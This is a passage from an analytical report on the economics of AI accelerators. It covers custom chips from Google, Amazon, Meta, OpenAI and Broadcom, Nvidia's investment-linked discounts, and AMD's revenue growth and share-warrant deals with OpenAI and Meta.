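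break-even volume = fixed design cost / saving per chip

According to TechRound, Reuters has estimated that one version of an AI chip could cost $500 million to design, and that software and supporting systems could double the bill. By Epoch AI's figures, each TPU costs Google about $22,000 less than Nvidia GPUs with the same total rated speed, which cost $34,000. At that saving, Google would recover $500 million after about 23,000 chips and $1 billion after about 45,000.

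Google received about 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026, so it would pass the break-even point of 45,000 in less than a week. A programme costing $10 billion per generation would recover its cost in under two months of deliveries. A company that needs only 10,000 accelerators would save $220 million, which is less than half the cheaper design bill. A high Nvidia price therefore gives its largest customers a much stronger reason to leave than it gives smaller ones.

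The saving shrinks if Nvidia improves its products while the customer is still designing its own chip. If Nvidia doubles its chip's speed at the same price, the GPUs equivalent to one TPU cost $17,000, the saving falls to $5,000, and break-even on a $1 billion design rises from 45,000 chips to 200,000. The design may also fail. The first manufacturing run, or tape-out, costs tens of millions of dollars and usually takes about six months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, and the customer may have to repeat it. If a project has a 50% chance of producing a useful chip, the expected saving halves and the break-even volume doubles. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip after years of work.

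A customer can avoid the cost of designing a chip by buying one that another company has already developed. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *TPUv7* that Anthropic is paying about $10 billion for 400,000 TPUs in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. They also estimate total cost of ownership, which includes buying, housing, powering and running a machine. By this measure, a TPU costs Google about 44% less than an equivalent chip in Nvidia's GB200 server, and costs an outside customer up to 30% less after Google adds its profit. SemiAnalysis later tested TPUs on inference and found that they delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, which would cut the cost of the same work by up to a third.

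AI may be lowering the fixed cost as well. OpenAI says its first chip, Jalapeño, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because its own models sped up some of the work. Anthropic has a chip team of only 15 people and uses its Claude models for engineering and design tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Both companies have an interest in advertising what their models can do, and OpenAI also relied on Broadcom's engineers. If design costs fell by half, break-even volumes would too, and many more customers would have a reason to design their own chips.

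Shortages, as well as high prices, attract challengers. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) presents Anthropic's project as a response to a shortage of processors. A buyer that can't get enough GPUs may accept another chip even if it saves no money.

### The value of an unused alternative

A second source of supply also lowers the price a customer pays the first supplier. Suppose a company plans to buy 500,000 GPUs from Nvidia at $35,000 each, and it develops a chip that would do the same work for $30,000, including the cost of moving its software. Nvidia then has to cut its price to about $30,000 to keep the order. The customer saves $2.5 billion, more than twice the $1 billion it might have spent designing the chip, without mass-producing its own chip.

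A customer that makes its own chip therefore saves money on the chips it makes and also gets a discount on the chips it still buys. For a company that spends tens of billions of dollars with Nvidia, the discount can be worth more. Reuters reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's chip project was partly meant to "strengthen OpenAI's negotiating leverage", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A customer's threat to switch to another chip has to be credible. A supplier with a long queue of other buyers can ignore a customer whose alternative chip hasn't been built, so the customer usually has to get its models running on the alternative and reserve some production. If the threat works, Nvidia keeps the order and its compute share doesn't change. Competition has still cost it money, but market share figures won't show how much.

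### Did OpenAI save 30%?

In the best-known example, Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before deploying a single TPU. The Decoder described this as a negotiated discount, but Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia invests in AI developers to avoid cutting prices, which would reduce its gross margin and alarm investors. The 30% figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of ownership costs, not from an invoice or a disclosed price.

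Two months earlier, Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, which is up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would receive non-voting shares, and OpenAI could spend the cash on Nvidia's chips (Siegler, 2025).

The percentage depends on whether the $10 billion is compared with total spending or with spending on chips alone. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia puts total spending at $50–60 billion per gigawatt, so the investment is 17–20% of the total. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. If that order was for 10 gigawatts, the chips cost $35 billion per gigawatt, and $10 billion is 29% of that. SemiAnalysis may have calculated its figure differently, but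 the two results are nearly the same.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the whole investment as a rebate. OpenAI gives Nvidia shares in return for the money. If the shares are worth what Nvidia pays, OpenAI saves nothing, because it could have sold them to someone else and bought its chips at full price. It saves only the amount by which Nvidia overpays, plus the value to OpenAI of raising so much money from one investor. If Nvidia paid $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, the discount would be $2 billion, or about 6% of the cost of the chips.

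Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI lapsed, and Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead, according to *The NVIDIA <-> OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*, by pq-cybarg, an anonymous compiler of Nvidia's investments. Even the full $30 billion is about 9% of $350 billion of chips. Nvidia has since also guaranteed up to $105 billion on the Ohio leases. It had considered $250 billion but cut the amount because investors worried about the risk, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia's guarantee could save it a lot in financing costs, but no one has published an estimate of how much.

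The evidence that OpenAI's alternatives influenced Nvidia is better than the evidence for the 30% figure. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang 'Scrambled' To Rescue a Stalled Deal From Collapse* that Huang hurried to save the agreement after OpenAI considered using TPUs. Nvidia responded that its investments don't oblige partners to use its hardware. In *How Jensen Huang is Using Nvidia Cash to Rule the AI Economy*, Gardizy and Wingfield list "threat deterrence" among the things Nvidia's investments buy.

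Other large customers can't easily get the same terms. According to TBPN Digest, Patel said in December 2025 that Meta couldn't copy OpenAI's arrangement because of Meta's size and public listing, and that this was one reason Meta was seriously considering TPUs. The digest mistakenly describes OpenAI as owning shares in Nvidia, so its account of the interview deserves some caution. If the point is right, Nvidia's support for one customer gives another a reason to buy elsewhere.

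This kind of support also doesn't reduce Nvidia's reported revenue or gross margin, because OpenAI or its cloud provider still pays full price for the chips. The cost appears only if the shares lose value or Nvidia has to honour its guarantees.

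## How do large customers' own chips take share?

A company that designs its own chip usually starts by running its own products on it. It may then rent the chip to others through its cloud service, and finally install it in data centres that other companies run. The last two steps bring the chip to buyers who would otherwise probably have used Nvidia's. Google has gone furthest with its TPU. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips on a large scale, while Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are mostly still at the first step.

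### Google starts with its own work

In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need about twice the computing capacity. Buying that many processors would have been very expensive, so Google designed a chip for inference alone. It began using the first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in its data centres in 2015.

Google's engineers described the chip in a 2017 paper. The chip was built around a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. The weights stayed in the grid while data moved across it, and each multiplier passed its result straight to its neighbour, so the chip needed few memory accesses. The multipliers worked on 8-bit whole numbers, which are precise enough for inference and need much less circuitry than the longer numbers that GPUs of the time used. On the kinds of neural network that made up 95% of Google's inference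 work, the paper reported speeds 15 to 30 times those of contemporary CPUs and GPUs. Google had designed the chip for those programs, so the results were weak evidence of how it would perform on other companies' programs.

The first TPU couldn't train models. The second generation could, from 2017, and Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

Google had an easier start than a company that sells chips. It could choose which programs to move, have its own engineers rewrite them, and keep other processors for the rest. It didn't have to persuade any customers, and a disappointing generation of chips would have cost it money but no sales. Google still buys Nvidia GPUs, partly because its cloud customers ask for them.

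Google and Anthropic received Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, in large numbers in 2026. In April Google introduced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i, as Nusca (2026) reported in *Google rolls out its latest custom AI chips*. The 8t is for training and the 8i for inference. Training processes many examples at once and mostly needs calculating speed. Inference has to read the weights from memory again for every word it produces, so memory often limits its speed. Broadcom's Hock Tan says the 8i has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

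Google also split the work between design partners, with Broadcom on the 8i and MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, on the 8t. Broadcom usually works on a "turnkey" basis, delivering a finished chip and adding its own margin. Google wants to avoid a markup of 15–20% by dividing up the job differently with MediaTek, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). On a chip that costs Google $12,000, that markup is roughly $1,600 to $2,000, or up to $2 billion on a million chips. Liu (2026) reports in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that Google plans to bring in more partners for its tenth generation. Google is now using a second supplier to bargain with Broadcom, as it used its TPUs to bargain with Nvidia.

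### Renting TPUs to outsiders

Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. Renters don't have to buy or house the systems and can leave when their contract ends, but they do have to get their software running on a different kind of chip. Apple did so, and said in 2024 that it had trained the language models behind its Apple Intelligence features on TPUs.

Many customers never choose a chip. A business that pays for Gemini uses whatever hardware Google has installed, and Google can replace that hardware without asking. Demand for Gemini therefore becomes demand for Google's own chips, called TPUs.

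Renting out chips also limits the designer's risk. If outside customers leave, Google can use the chips for its own products, which a neocloud full of Nvidia GPUs can't do.

Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said the company recovers the cost of its AI servers in less than two years overall, and in half that time for servers with its own chips, according to Liu (2026), *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*. These payback times are plausible. Suppose a GPU server costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after electricity and other running costs, so it pays for itself in two years. A TPU server that does the same work for the same rent but costs $50,000 pays for itself in one. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU costs Google 44% less to own than an equivalent Nvidia chip, which would produce a gap of nearly that size.

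Kurian is selling the service, though, and the shortage of computing power keeps rents high. If the figure also covers servers that Google uses itself, it depends on the price Google assigns to its own computing. A payback period under a year would be hard to sustain once customers could easily rent the same capacity elsewhere.

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Anthropic has taken TPUs to the third step. In October 2025 it announced an agreement with Google for up to a million of them, some bought and some rented. Some of the capacity is going into sites run by Fluidstack, a neocloud, starting in mid-2026, according to Apollo (2026), an investment firm helping to finance it. Tan said Broadcom delivered Ironwood "in high volume" to both Anthropic and Google in the quarter to early August, and expected to speed up deliveries to Anthropic in the next quarter.

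A second agreement gives Anthropic access to another 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027, according to EarningsBeat, a site that summarises companies' calls with investors. The first expansion is for a little over one gigawatt.

Other outside customers are less certain. SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2025 that Google would sell systems to several companies and named Meta as a large TPU customer. TrendForce cited a report that Meta could start by renting TPUs through Google's cloud in 2026. Meta competes with Google in advertising and AI, so it would be paying a rival for a basic input. Rivals do buy from each other when they can't get enough supply elsewhere, but Meta can also use its interest in TPUs to negotiate prices with Nvidia.

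At this step Google is effectively selling a merchant chip. It competes with Nvidia for the same order, in the same customer's building, and has to supply the support and spare parts that it could improvise when it used the chips itself.

### Did Google cut its orders for 2027?

Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who surveys component suppliers, reported in November 2026 that Google had cut its planned 2027 purchases of the 8i family by about a million chips, or 20%. That implies a drop from about five million to about four million. Most of the cut falls on the more expensive version, the 8i Max. Kuo expects Google to order more of MediaTek's 8t but says the details aren't settled, according to *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*, a brief from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体.

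Kuo attributes the change to Google being short of both chips and electricity and choosing to prioritize frontier model research. Research needs training chips, so the 8t gains at the expense of the 8i. If he is right, the change isn't a sign of weaker demand for TPUs. Google has not confirmed his explanation, and his surveys of suppliers can't show how much of the capacity Broadcom might resell to someone else.

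Broadcom's shares fell about 12% on one Friday, mainly because of the reported cut, according to *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. A million chips at Ironwood's estimated price of $12,000 would be worth $12 billion, about a tenth of the AI revenue that Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027, and the 8i Max probably costs more. But the cut matters to Nvidia only if the total number of TPUs changes, and the increase in 8t orders could offset the whole cut.

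Forecasts of that total have risen quickly. In 2025 TrendForce relayed an estimate of 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Wccftech's later *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”* cites a forecast of 10–11 million for 2027 from the research firm FundaAI. For 2028, the brokerage Fubon expects Google to order 12–15 million, compared with 12.4 million data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Even if cut by a million chips, the newer 2027 forecast would be nearly twice the one made in 2025.

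The 2028 comparison counts chips, so Google could be ahead in units while Nvidia stayed well ahead in revenue.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon followed the same route with a smaller range of customers. Its chip subsidiary released Inferentia, for inference, in 2019 and then Trainium, which also handles training. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of the second generation, Trainium2, by February 2026. By this report's earlier estimates of price and speed, those chips cost Amazon about $5.6 billion and have the combined rated speed of about 930,000 H100s. Buying that speed from Nvidia at $25,000 per H100 would have cost about $23 billion. Amazon might have bought less at that price, so $23 billion is an upper limit on the sales Nvidia lost.

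Anthropic is by far the most important user of Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic to train and run its Claude models, and said it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. If that happened, Anthropic was using most of the Trainium2 chips in existence. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it has in effect financed part of the demand for its own chip.

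Amazon said in February 2026 that its Trainium chips and Graviton processors together had a revenue run rate of more than $10 billion a year, which is the latest period's revenue multiplied up to a full year. Only part of that comes from accelerators, because Graviton is an ordinary CPU that competes with Intel's and AMD's. Amazon also earns the money as rent over several years, so its first-year revenue from a Trainium fleet would be smaller than Nvidia's from selling an equal fleet, even if customers paid the same for both over the fleet's life.

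Trainium3 followed in December 2025. Amazon can link up to 144 of the chips in one system, and many such systems form what it calls an UltraCluster. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* cites these clusters and Google's TPU pods, which are large groups of linked TPUs, as one reason why custom chips could outsell data-centre GPUs by 2028, with more than 15 million custom chips shipped.

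### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023. Its second, the inference chip Maia 200, entered Microsoft's own data centres in January 2026. Microsoft is now looking for outside customers for Maia 200, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Microsoft could rent out Maia through its large cloud business, but Microsoft and Meta each make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do, according to Epoch AI.

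Meta has no general cloud business through which to rent out its chips, so it has had to use them all in its own products. They run the models that choose which posts and advertisements to show on Facebook and Instagram. IEEE ComSoc lists a roadmap that moves from this work to generative AI in stages. The MTIA 300 trains ranking and recommendation models, the 400 adds generative AI, and the 450 and 500 are for generating text and images. Meta plans to install the 500 in large numbers only in late 2027. In September 2026 Broadcom's Hock Tan expected production shipments of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendation to start within weeks. PureSource News reports that Broadcom expects to supply Meta with 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

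Ranking is a good first workload for a custom chip. Ranking models are smaller than large language models and Meta runs them constantly, so it can predict years ahead what the chip will have to do. Generative models change much faster, so the 450 and 500 would be a harder task than Meta has managed so far.

The newest of these chips is OpenAI's Jalapeño. Broadcom shipped the first units in the quarter to August 2026, and OpenAI is already preparing the second generation for its first manufacturing run, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI has a contract to install 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and a broader commitment to reach 10 gigawatts by 2029. Broadcom says it has "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts beyond the 1.3. Taken at face value, the two figures add up to a little over 6 of the 10 gigawatts. The rest depends on orders OpenAI hasn't placed and money it hasn't raised.

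OpenAI also lacks the older fleet of in-house chips that Google could learn from and the cloud business where Google could use up a disappointing generation. It can, however, fill almost any amount of working capacity with its own users.

### What Broadcom's accounts reveal

Google and Meta don't publish what they spend on their own accelerators. Broadcom supplies Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its quarterly results are the best public source on the custom-chip market.

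Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, up 221% on a year earlier and 54% on the quarter before (Broadcom, 2026). That was about twice the 103% growth Nvidia reported in its latest quarter, though from a much smaller base. Tan said accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's total, or about $12.2 billion, and networking chips made up the rest. At Epoch AI's estimated price, the quarter's Google TPUs were worth about $9.6 billion, nearly four-fifths of the accelerator revenue. All other customers together accounted for little more than $2.5 billion. Custom chips outside Google and Amazon were still a small business in the summer of 2026.

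Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI revenue in the following quarter, which would bring fiscal 2026 to nearly $58 billion. Tan's targets are about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, about four times the fiscal 2026 figure. Orders give the fiscal 2027 target firm support. Broadcom took more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter to May, nearly three times its AI revenue in that quarter, and Tan says it has secured enough supply for both years. It has six main customers and also holds $6 billion of purchase orders from two that it hasn't named.

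Tan presented the targets as cautious. "We can ship significantly more," Millward quotes him as saying, but he wasn't sure customers could install the chips on time, because data-centre buildings and memory are running late. The 2028 target is more doubtful than the 2027 one because it depends on a handful of customers, and Google reportedly changed its plan within three months of the announcement.

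Tan also said that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI chips over the two years, and mentioned 30 gigawatts of capacity, which works out at just under $12 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia's proposed $350 billion order from OpenAI was for 10 gigawatts, Nvidia would receive about $35 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would then lose three times as much revenue as Broadcom gained on each gigawatt that moved from Nvidia's chips to those of a Broadcom customer.

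Both figures are rough. Tan said that customers won't necessarily have installed all 30 gigawatts by the end of the period, and the size of the OpenAI order is an assumption. Memory may also explain part of the gap, since Millward reports that Broadcom doesn't supply it to customers. If the memory Broadcom doesn't supply includes the HBM beside the processor, Epoch AI's $12,000 price for a TPU covers parts that Google buys from someone else, and Broadcom's revenue would correspond to more chips than the calculation above suggests.

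Broadcom's accounts also give an idea of what it earns on this work. Its gross margin, before certain accounting charges, fell from 78% to 75% in a year as accelerators grew faster than more profitable products. The change between two successive quarters is more informative:

- Revenue rose by $7.4 billion between the quarter to May and the quarter to August, and gross profit by $5.1 billion.
- Software contributed about $1.55 billion of the extra revenue. Even if all of this was profit, chips contributed $3.5 billion of gross profit on $5.85 billion of revenue.
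- The gross margin on the additional chip sales was therefore about 60%.

The extra chips include networking products, which probably have higher margins, so the margin on accelerators was probably somewhat lower. The result fits the 50–65% that Epoch AI assumes. Tan told analysts to look at operating margin instead, because costs such as research hardly grow with sales. Broadcom's research spending, excluding stock-based pay, rose only 5% in a year when revenue rose 86%.

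Broadcom's results cover only part of the custom chip market, because Marvell is the design partner for Amazon and Microsoft, and MediaTek for Google's TPU 8t. Counterpoint Research expects MediaTek to ship nearly five million custom chips in 2028, more than ten times its 2026 total and 26% of all custom chips for AI servers. If Google moves more work to MediaTek, Broadcom could miss its targets even as custom chips continue to take share from Nvidia.

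### Who pays for the AI developers' chips

Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising profits, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet, so Broadcom has arranged for outside investors to lend the money. In June 2026 it set up a financing platform with the investment firm Apollo and Blackstone's credit arm. The platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom-based capacity by the end of 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

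The lenders put their money into a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold a particular set of assets and debts. An arrangement of this kind normally works as follows:

1. The vehicle borrows from the investors.
2. It uses the money to buy the chips and related equipment, and the chip company records the sale.
3. The AI developer uses the equipment and pays for it over several years.
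4. The vehicle uses those payments to repay the lenders.

Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the aim was to "bridge the gap" between the two developers' current cash flow and the large sums they have to invest up front.

The first loan was $35 billion, for Anthropic's expansion of just over one gigawatt. That is about three times Broadcom's apparent revenue per gigawatt, presumably because the loan also covers memory, racks and other equipment. At the same rate, the platform's headline capacity of 20 gigawatts would need as much as $700 billion. The investors have committed about 5% of that so far, so most of the funding for that goal is not yet in place.

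Nvidia supports its customers with its own money and guarantees. Under Broadcom's arrangement, outside lenders carry the risk that Anthropic can't pay, except for any part Broadcom has guaranteed. Both methods let a supplier record revenue from a customer that couldn't yet afford the purchase. They also leave Nvidia and Broadcom dependent on the same few AI developers. If OpenAI earned less than expected, it could cut its orders for both Nvidia's GPUs and Jalapeño.

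### Are the chips as good as Nvidia's?

On the September call, Tan claimed that the TPU 8i "is comparable, if not surpasses," Nvidia's Vera Rubin. He also claimed that Jalapeño beats the Blackwell generation on response time, total output and power use, matches Vera Rubin on OpenAI's own workloads, and runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. He argued that a chip designed together with the model it will run can always outperform a general one.

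Tan sells both chips, and he chose the comparisons. OpenAI's models are the most favourable test for a chip built around them. Along with his remark about Vera Rubin, he pointed out that Broadcom was shipping the 8i before its competitor MediaTek had shipped the 8t, although work on the 8t had started first.

The best independent evidence is SemiAnalysis's inference test, in which TPUs delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, both Blackwell chips. The test supports the claim that TPUs are cheaper to run than the previous Nvidia generation, at least on some models, but it doesn't show how they compare with Rubin. The result also depends on Nvidia's prices as much as its engineering. If Nvidia cut the total cost of its systems by a third, the 50% lead would disappear.

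Anthropic's orders are also evidence that TPUs perform well. It can choose among TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it would be unlikely to commit to gigawatts of TPUs if they performed badly. But it is buying during a shortage, when a developer may take any chip that works, so its orders show only that TPUs are good enough at their price, which is a weaker claim than Tan's.

Jalapeño may be worth building for OpenAI even if it is somewhat slower than Vera Rubin. Chips for 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $45 billion at Nvidia's apparent price. If Jalapeño halved that, OpenAI would save more than $20 billion in 2027 alone, many times any published estimate of what it costs to design an accelerator.

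### Where the route gets harder

A company that orders specialised chips has to predict what it will need several years later. Google, for example, reportedly changed its plan for 2027 to get more capacity for training and less for inference. A company with only general-purpose GPUs could have moved many of them from one job to the other with a software change, but Google had to alter its orders for two different chips from two design partners. The next generation may be partly a response to this problem. Wccftech describes a planned chip called Triggerfish, also developed with MediaTek, that adds a CPU to the package so that it can switch between training and inference. Google expects to start making it in late 2027.

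Customers' chip programmes also run late or fail. Meta abandoned an inference chip after a small trial and then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022, Reuters reported in 2025. Microsoft delayed the chip that became Maia 200 from 2025 to 2026. When this happens, the customer goes back to Nvidia, often in a hurry and with little bargaining power. A company with its own chip programme can therefore buy more from Nvidia than it planned, so the capacity it announces for its own chips is a poor guide to Nvidia's losses until those chips are running.

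Every successful programme competes with Nvidia for the same factories and memory. At the end of 2025, demand for TPUs looked strong through 2027, but shortages of advanced packaging and memory were likely to hold back production in 2026, according to Liu and Chen in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*. The ninth-generation TPU will worsen the shortages. Fubon expects it to contain four compute dies and says Google's use of factory capacity will more than double between 2027 and 2028. That may force Google to use Intel's factories as well as TSMC's.

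Intel is developing the packaging for Humufish, a Google TPU due in the second half of 2027. The method, EMIB-T, connects the dies through small bridges embedded in the base and would reduce Google's dependence on TSMC's CoWoS. In trials, 90% of Intel's packages have worked. Kuo, in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, calls this encouraging but notes that established packaging methods usually yield more than 98%. He adds that going from 90% to 98% is harder than reaching 90%, and that trial yields differ from those in mass production.

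Since a failed package can waste its dies and memory, Google would need parts for 111 chips to get 100 working ones at a 90% yield, compared with 102 at a 98% yield. The lower yield would use about 9% more memory for the same number of TPUs.

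## How far have AMD and the startups got?

AMD competes with Nvidia directly, selling the same buyers a programmable GPU that does the same jobs. Most of the startups instead build chips for one job, usually inference, and these chips respond to each user much faster than a GPU can. By late 2026 AMD was selling several billion dollars' worth of AI chips a quarter. Cerebras, the best-known startup still competing on its own, had quarterly revenue of a little over $200 million.

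### AMD's sales since 2023

AMD launched its first widely bought AI accelerator, the MI300X, in December 2023. It sold more than $400 million of data-centre GPUs that quarter and more than $5 billion in 2024. Growth then stalled, partly because the American government restricted exports of the MI308, a version AMD designed for China. AMD (2025) reported no revenue from that chip in China in the third quarter of 2025. Growth resumed with the next generation, the MI350 series, which AMD says became the fastest-selling new product in its history.

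AMD doesn't publish a quarterly figure for AI chips. It reports one for its data-centre business, which also includes its EPYC server CPUs.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $9.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $10.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $10.3 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.5 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $13.4 billion | $8.5 billion |
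| Q4 2026 (forecast) | about $17 billion | about $12 billion |

AMD forecast the total in the last row, and the data-centre part follows from its statement that the segment would more than double over the year.

AMD said on its November call with analysts that it expects AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AI chips must therefore have brought in less than half of the $8.5 billion in the third quarter, or under $4.3 billion. In the fourth quarter they should bring in more than $6 billion, a rise of over 40% in three months.

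Nvidia's total revenue in its latest quarter was about $116 billion. AMD's AI revenue was therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's total, up from about 2% at the end of 2023. AMD has grown faster than Nvidia, but from a tiny base, and the ratio has risen by at most two percentage points in nearly three years. Futurum estimates that AMD has about 4.5% of the data-centre GPU market, which is consistent with this.

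AMD forecasts that in 2027 its total revenue will grow by more than 80%, its server CPU revenue will double and its AI revenue will grow faster still. Data centres would then supply over 80% of its revenue. AMD's 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion, so these forecasts imply at least $94 billion in 2027, including at least $75 billion from data centres. If CPUs make up a little over half of 2026 data-centre revenue and then double, AI chips would bring in roughly $35–40 billion in 2027. According to AllMind's summary of AMD's call a year earlier, the company had told investors to expect "tens of billions" by 2027.

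Even $40 billion would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's current annual rate of sales. Supply also limits AMD's sales. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand exceeds what the company can make, and AMD has only about 11% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026.

### Helios

Nvidia started selling whole racks before AMD had one, so for two years AMD offered large customers a competitive chip but no competitive rack. AMD's response is Helios, a rack that combines its own CPUs with 72 MI455X GPUs, the same number of GPUs as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than a Rubin. Storing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes at least three of AMD's chips or four of Nvidia's.

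The extra memory is AMD's clearest advantage, because a customer can run a model on fewer chips or serve more users with the same number. But it also makes the chip expensive to build, and memory prices are rising. AMD expects its adjusted gross margin to slip from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter, when Helios sales will grow most. Nvidia's margin is around 75%.

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all have their first Helios racks running, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). They include nearly every large American AI developer outside Google, but their first racks are far short of a full deployment. Meta was still testing its early systems in November, according to a Reuters report cited in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026). Su told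 analysts that customers had seen "very strong performance", but no independent test has yet compared Helios with Vera Rubin.

AMD and its customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD's chips in 2027. Su says that AMD already knows which data centres most of them will go to. Delays in constructing buildings or supplying power could still push some of the revenue into 2028, as they could for Broadcom.

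### What does OpenAI really pay?

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 series (the family that includes the MI455X) in the second half of 2026. In return AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a contract that lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

The shares vest, or become available to OpenAI, in stages as it buys more chips. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, and each stage has technical and commercial conditions. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports that the price has passed $600, one of the thresholds in a matching agreement with Meta. The purchase conditions still apply, however, and no shares had vested by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1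 Billion* (2026).

The shares work as a rebate whose size depends on AMD's share price. When the two companies signed, AMD traded at about $165, so 160 million shares were worth $26 billion, or $4.4 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. In early November 2026 the price was about $484, so the same shares were worth $77 billion, or nearly $13 billion per gigawatt.

AMD doesn't publish what it charges per gigawatt. If its 2027 AI revenue is $35–40 billion and comes from 3 gigawatts of chips, the price is about $12–13 billion per gigawatt. In that case the rebate was worth about a third of the price when OpenAI signed, and would now be worth nearly all of it. OpenAI could in principle buy the chips, sell the shares and get most of its money back. If AMD charged $35 billion per gigawatt, as Nvidia appears to, the rebate at the November share price would be 37% of the chips' price.

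These figures are an upper limit on the rebate, because OpenAI will receive all the shares only if it takes all 6 gigawatts and AMD's stock meets its highest target. The price of the chips is also uncertain, since some of the 2027 revenue could be for chips that customers install in 2028. But under any of these assumptions, OpenAI's price after the rebate is well below AMD's invoice price.

AMD's shareholders bear the cost of the warrants. If OpenAI and Meta exercised both in full, they would own about 16% of the company. Existing shareholders may still gain overall, because the orders helped raise the share price. AMD receives the full invoice price in cash, and the warrant gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying until the last stage vests. A plain price cut would have lowered AMD's gross margin at once, and its other customers would have known what discount to ask for.

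Meta got the same terms from AMD in February 2026, when it signed an agreement for up to 6 gigawatts and a warrant for another 160 million shares. Dylan Patel had doubted that Meta could copy OpenAI's arrangement with Nvidia, but it could make a similar one with AMD because the shares came from the supplier. AMD and Nvidia have since agreed to buy $1 billion and $3 billion of shares, respectively, in Meta's latest offering, according to Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*.

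AMD first recorded a charge for the warrants in the third quarter of 2026, when deliveries began. The charge was $1,097 million, as Colliander (2026) reports in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. That is at least 25% of AMD's AI revenue for the quarter, though the comparison is loose because the charge also reflects changes in the value of the warrants. AMD leaves the charge out of the adjusted earnings that most analysts follow, so an investor who reads only those figures sees the revenue from OpenAI and Meta but not the charge for the warrants AMD granted to get it.

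### Why smaller clouds buy AMD

Oracle is the largest cloud company to make a big public commitment to renting out AMD's chips. Several smaller ones have followed, including Crusoe, Vultr, DigitalOcean and TensorWave. In 2025, Crusoe ordered about 13,000 MI355X chips, worth about $400 million. TensorWave rents out only AMD hardware.

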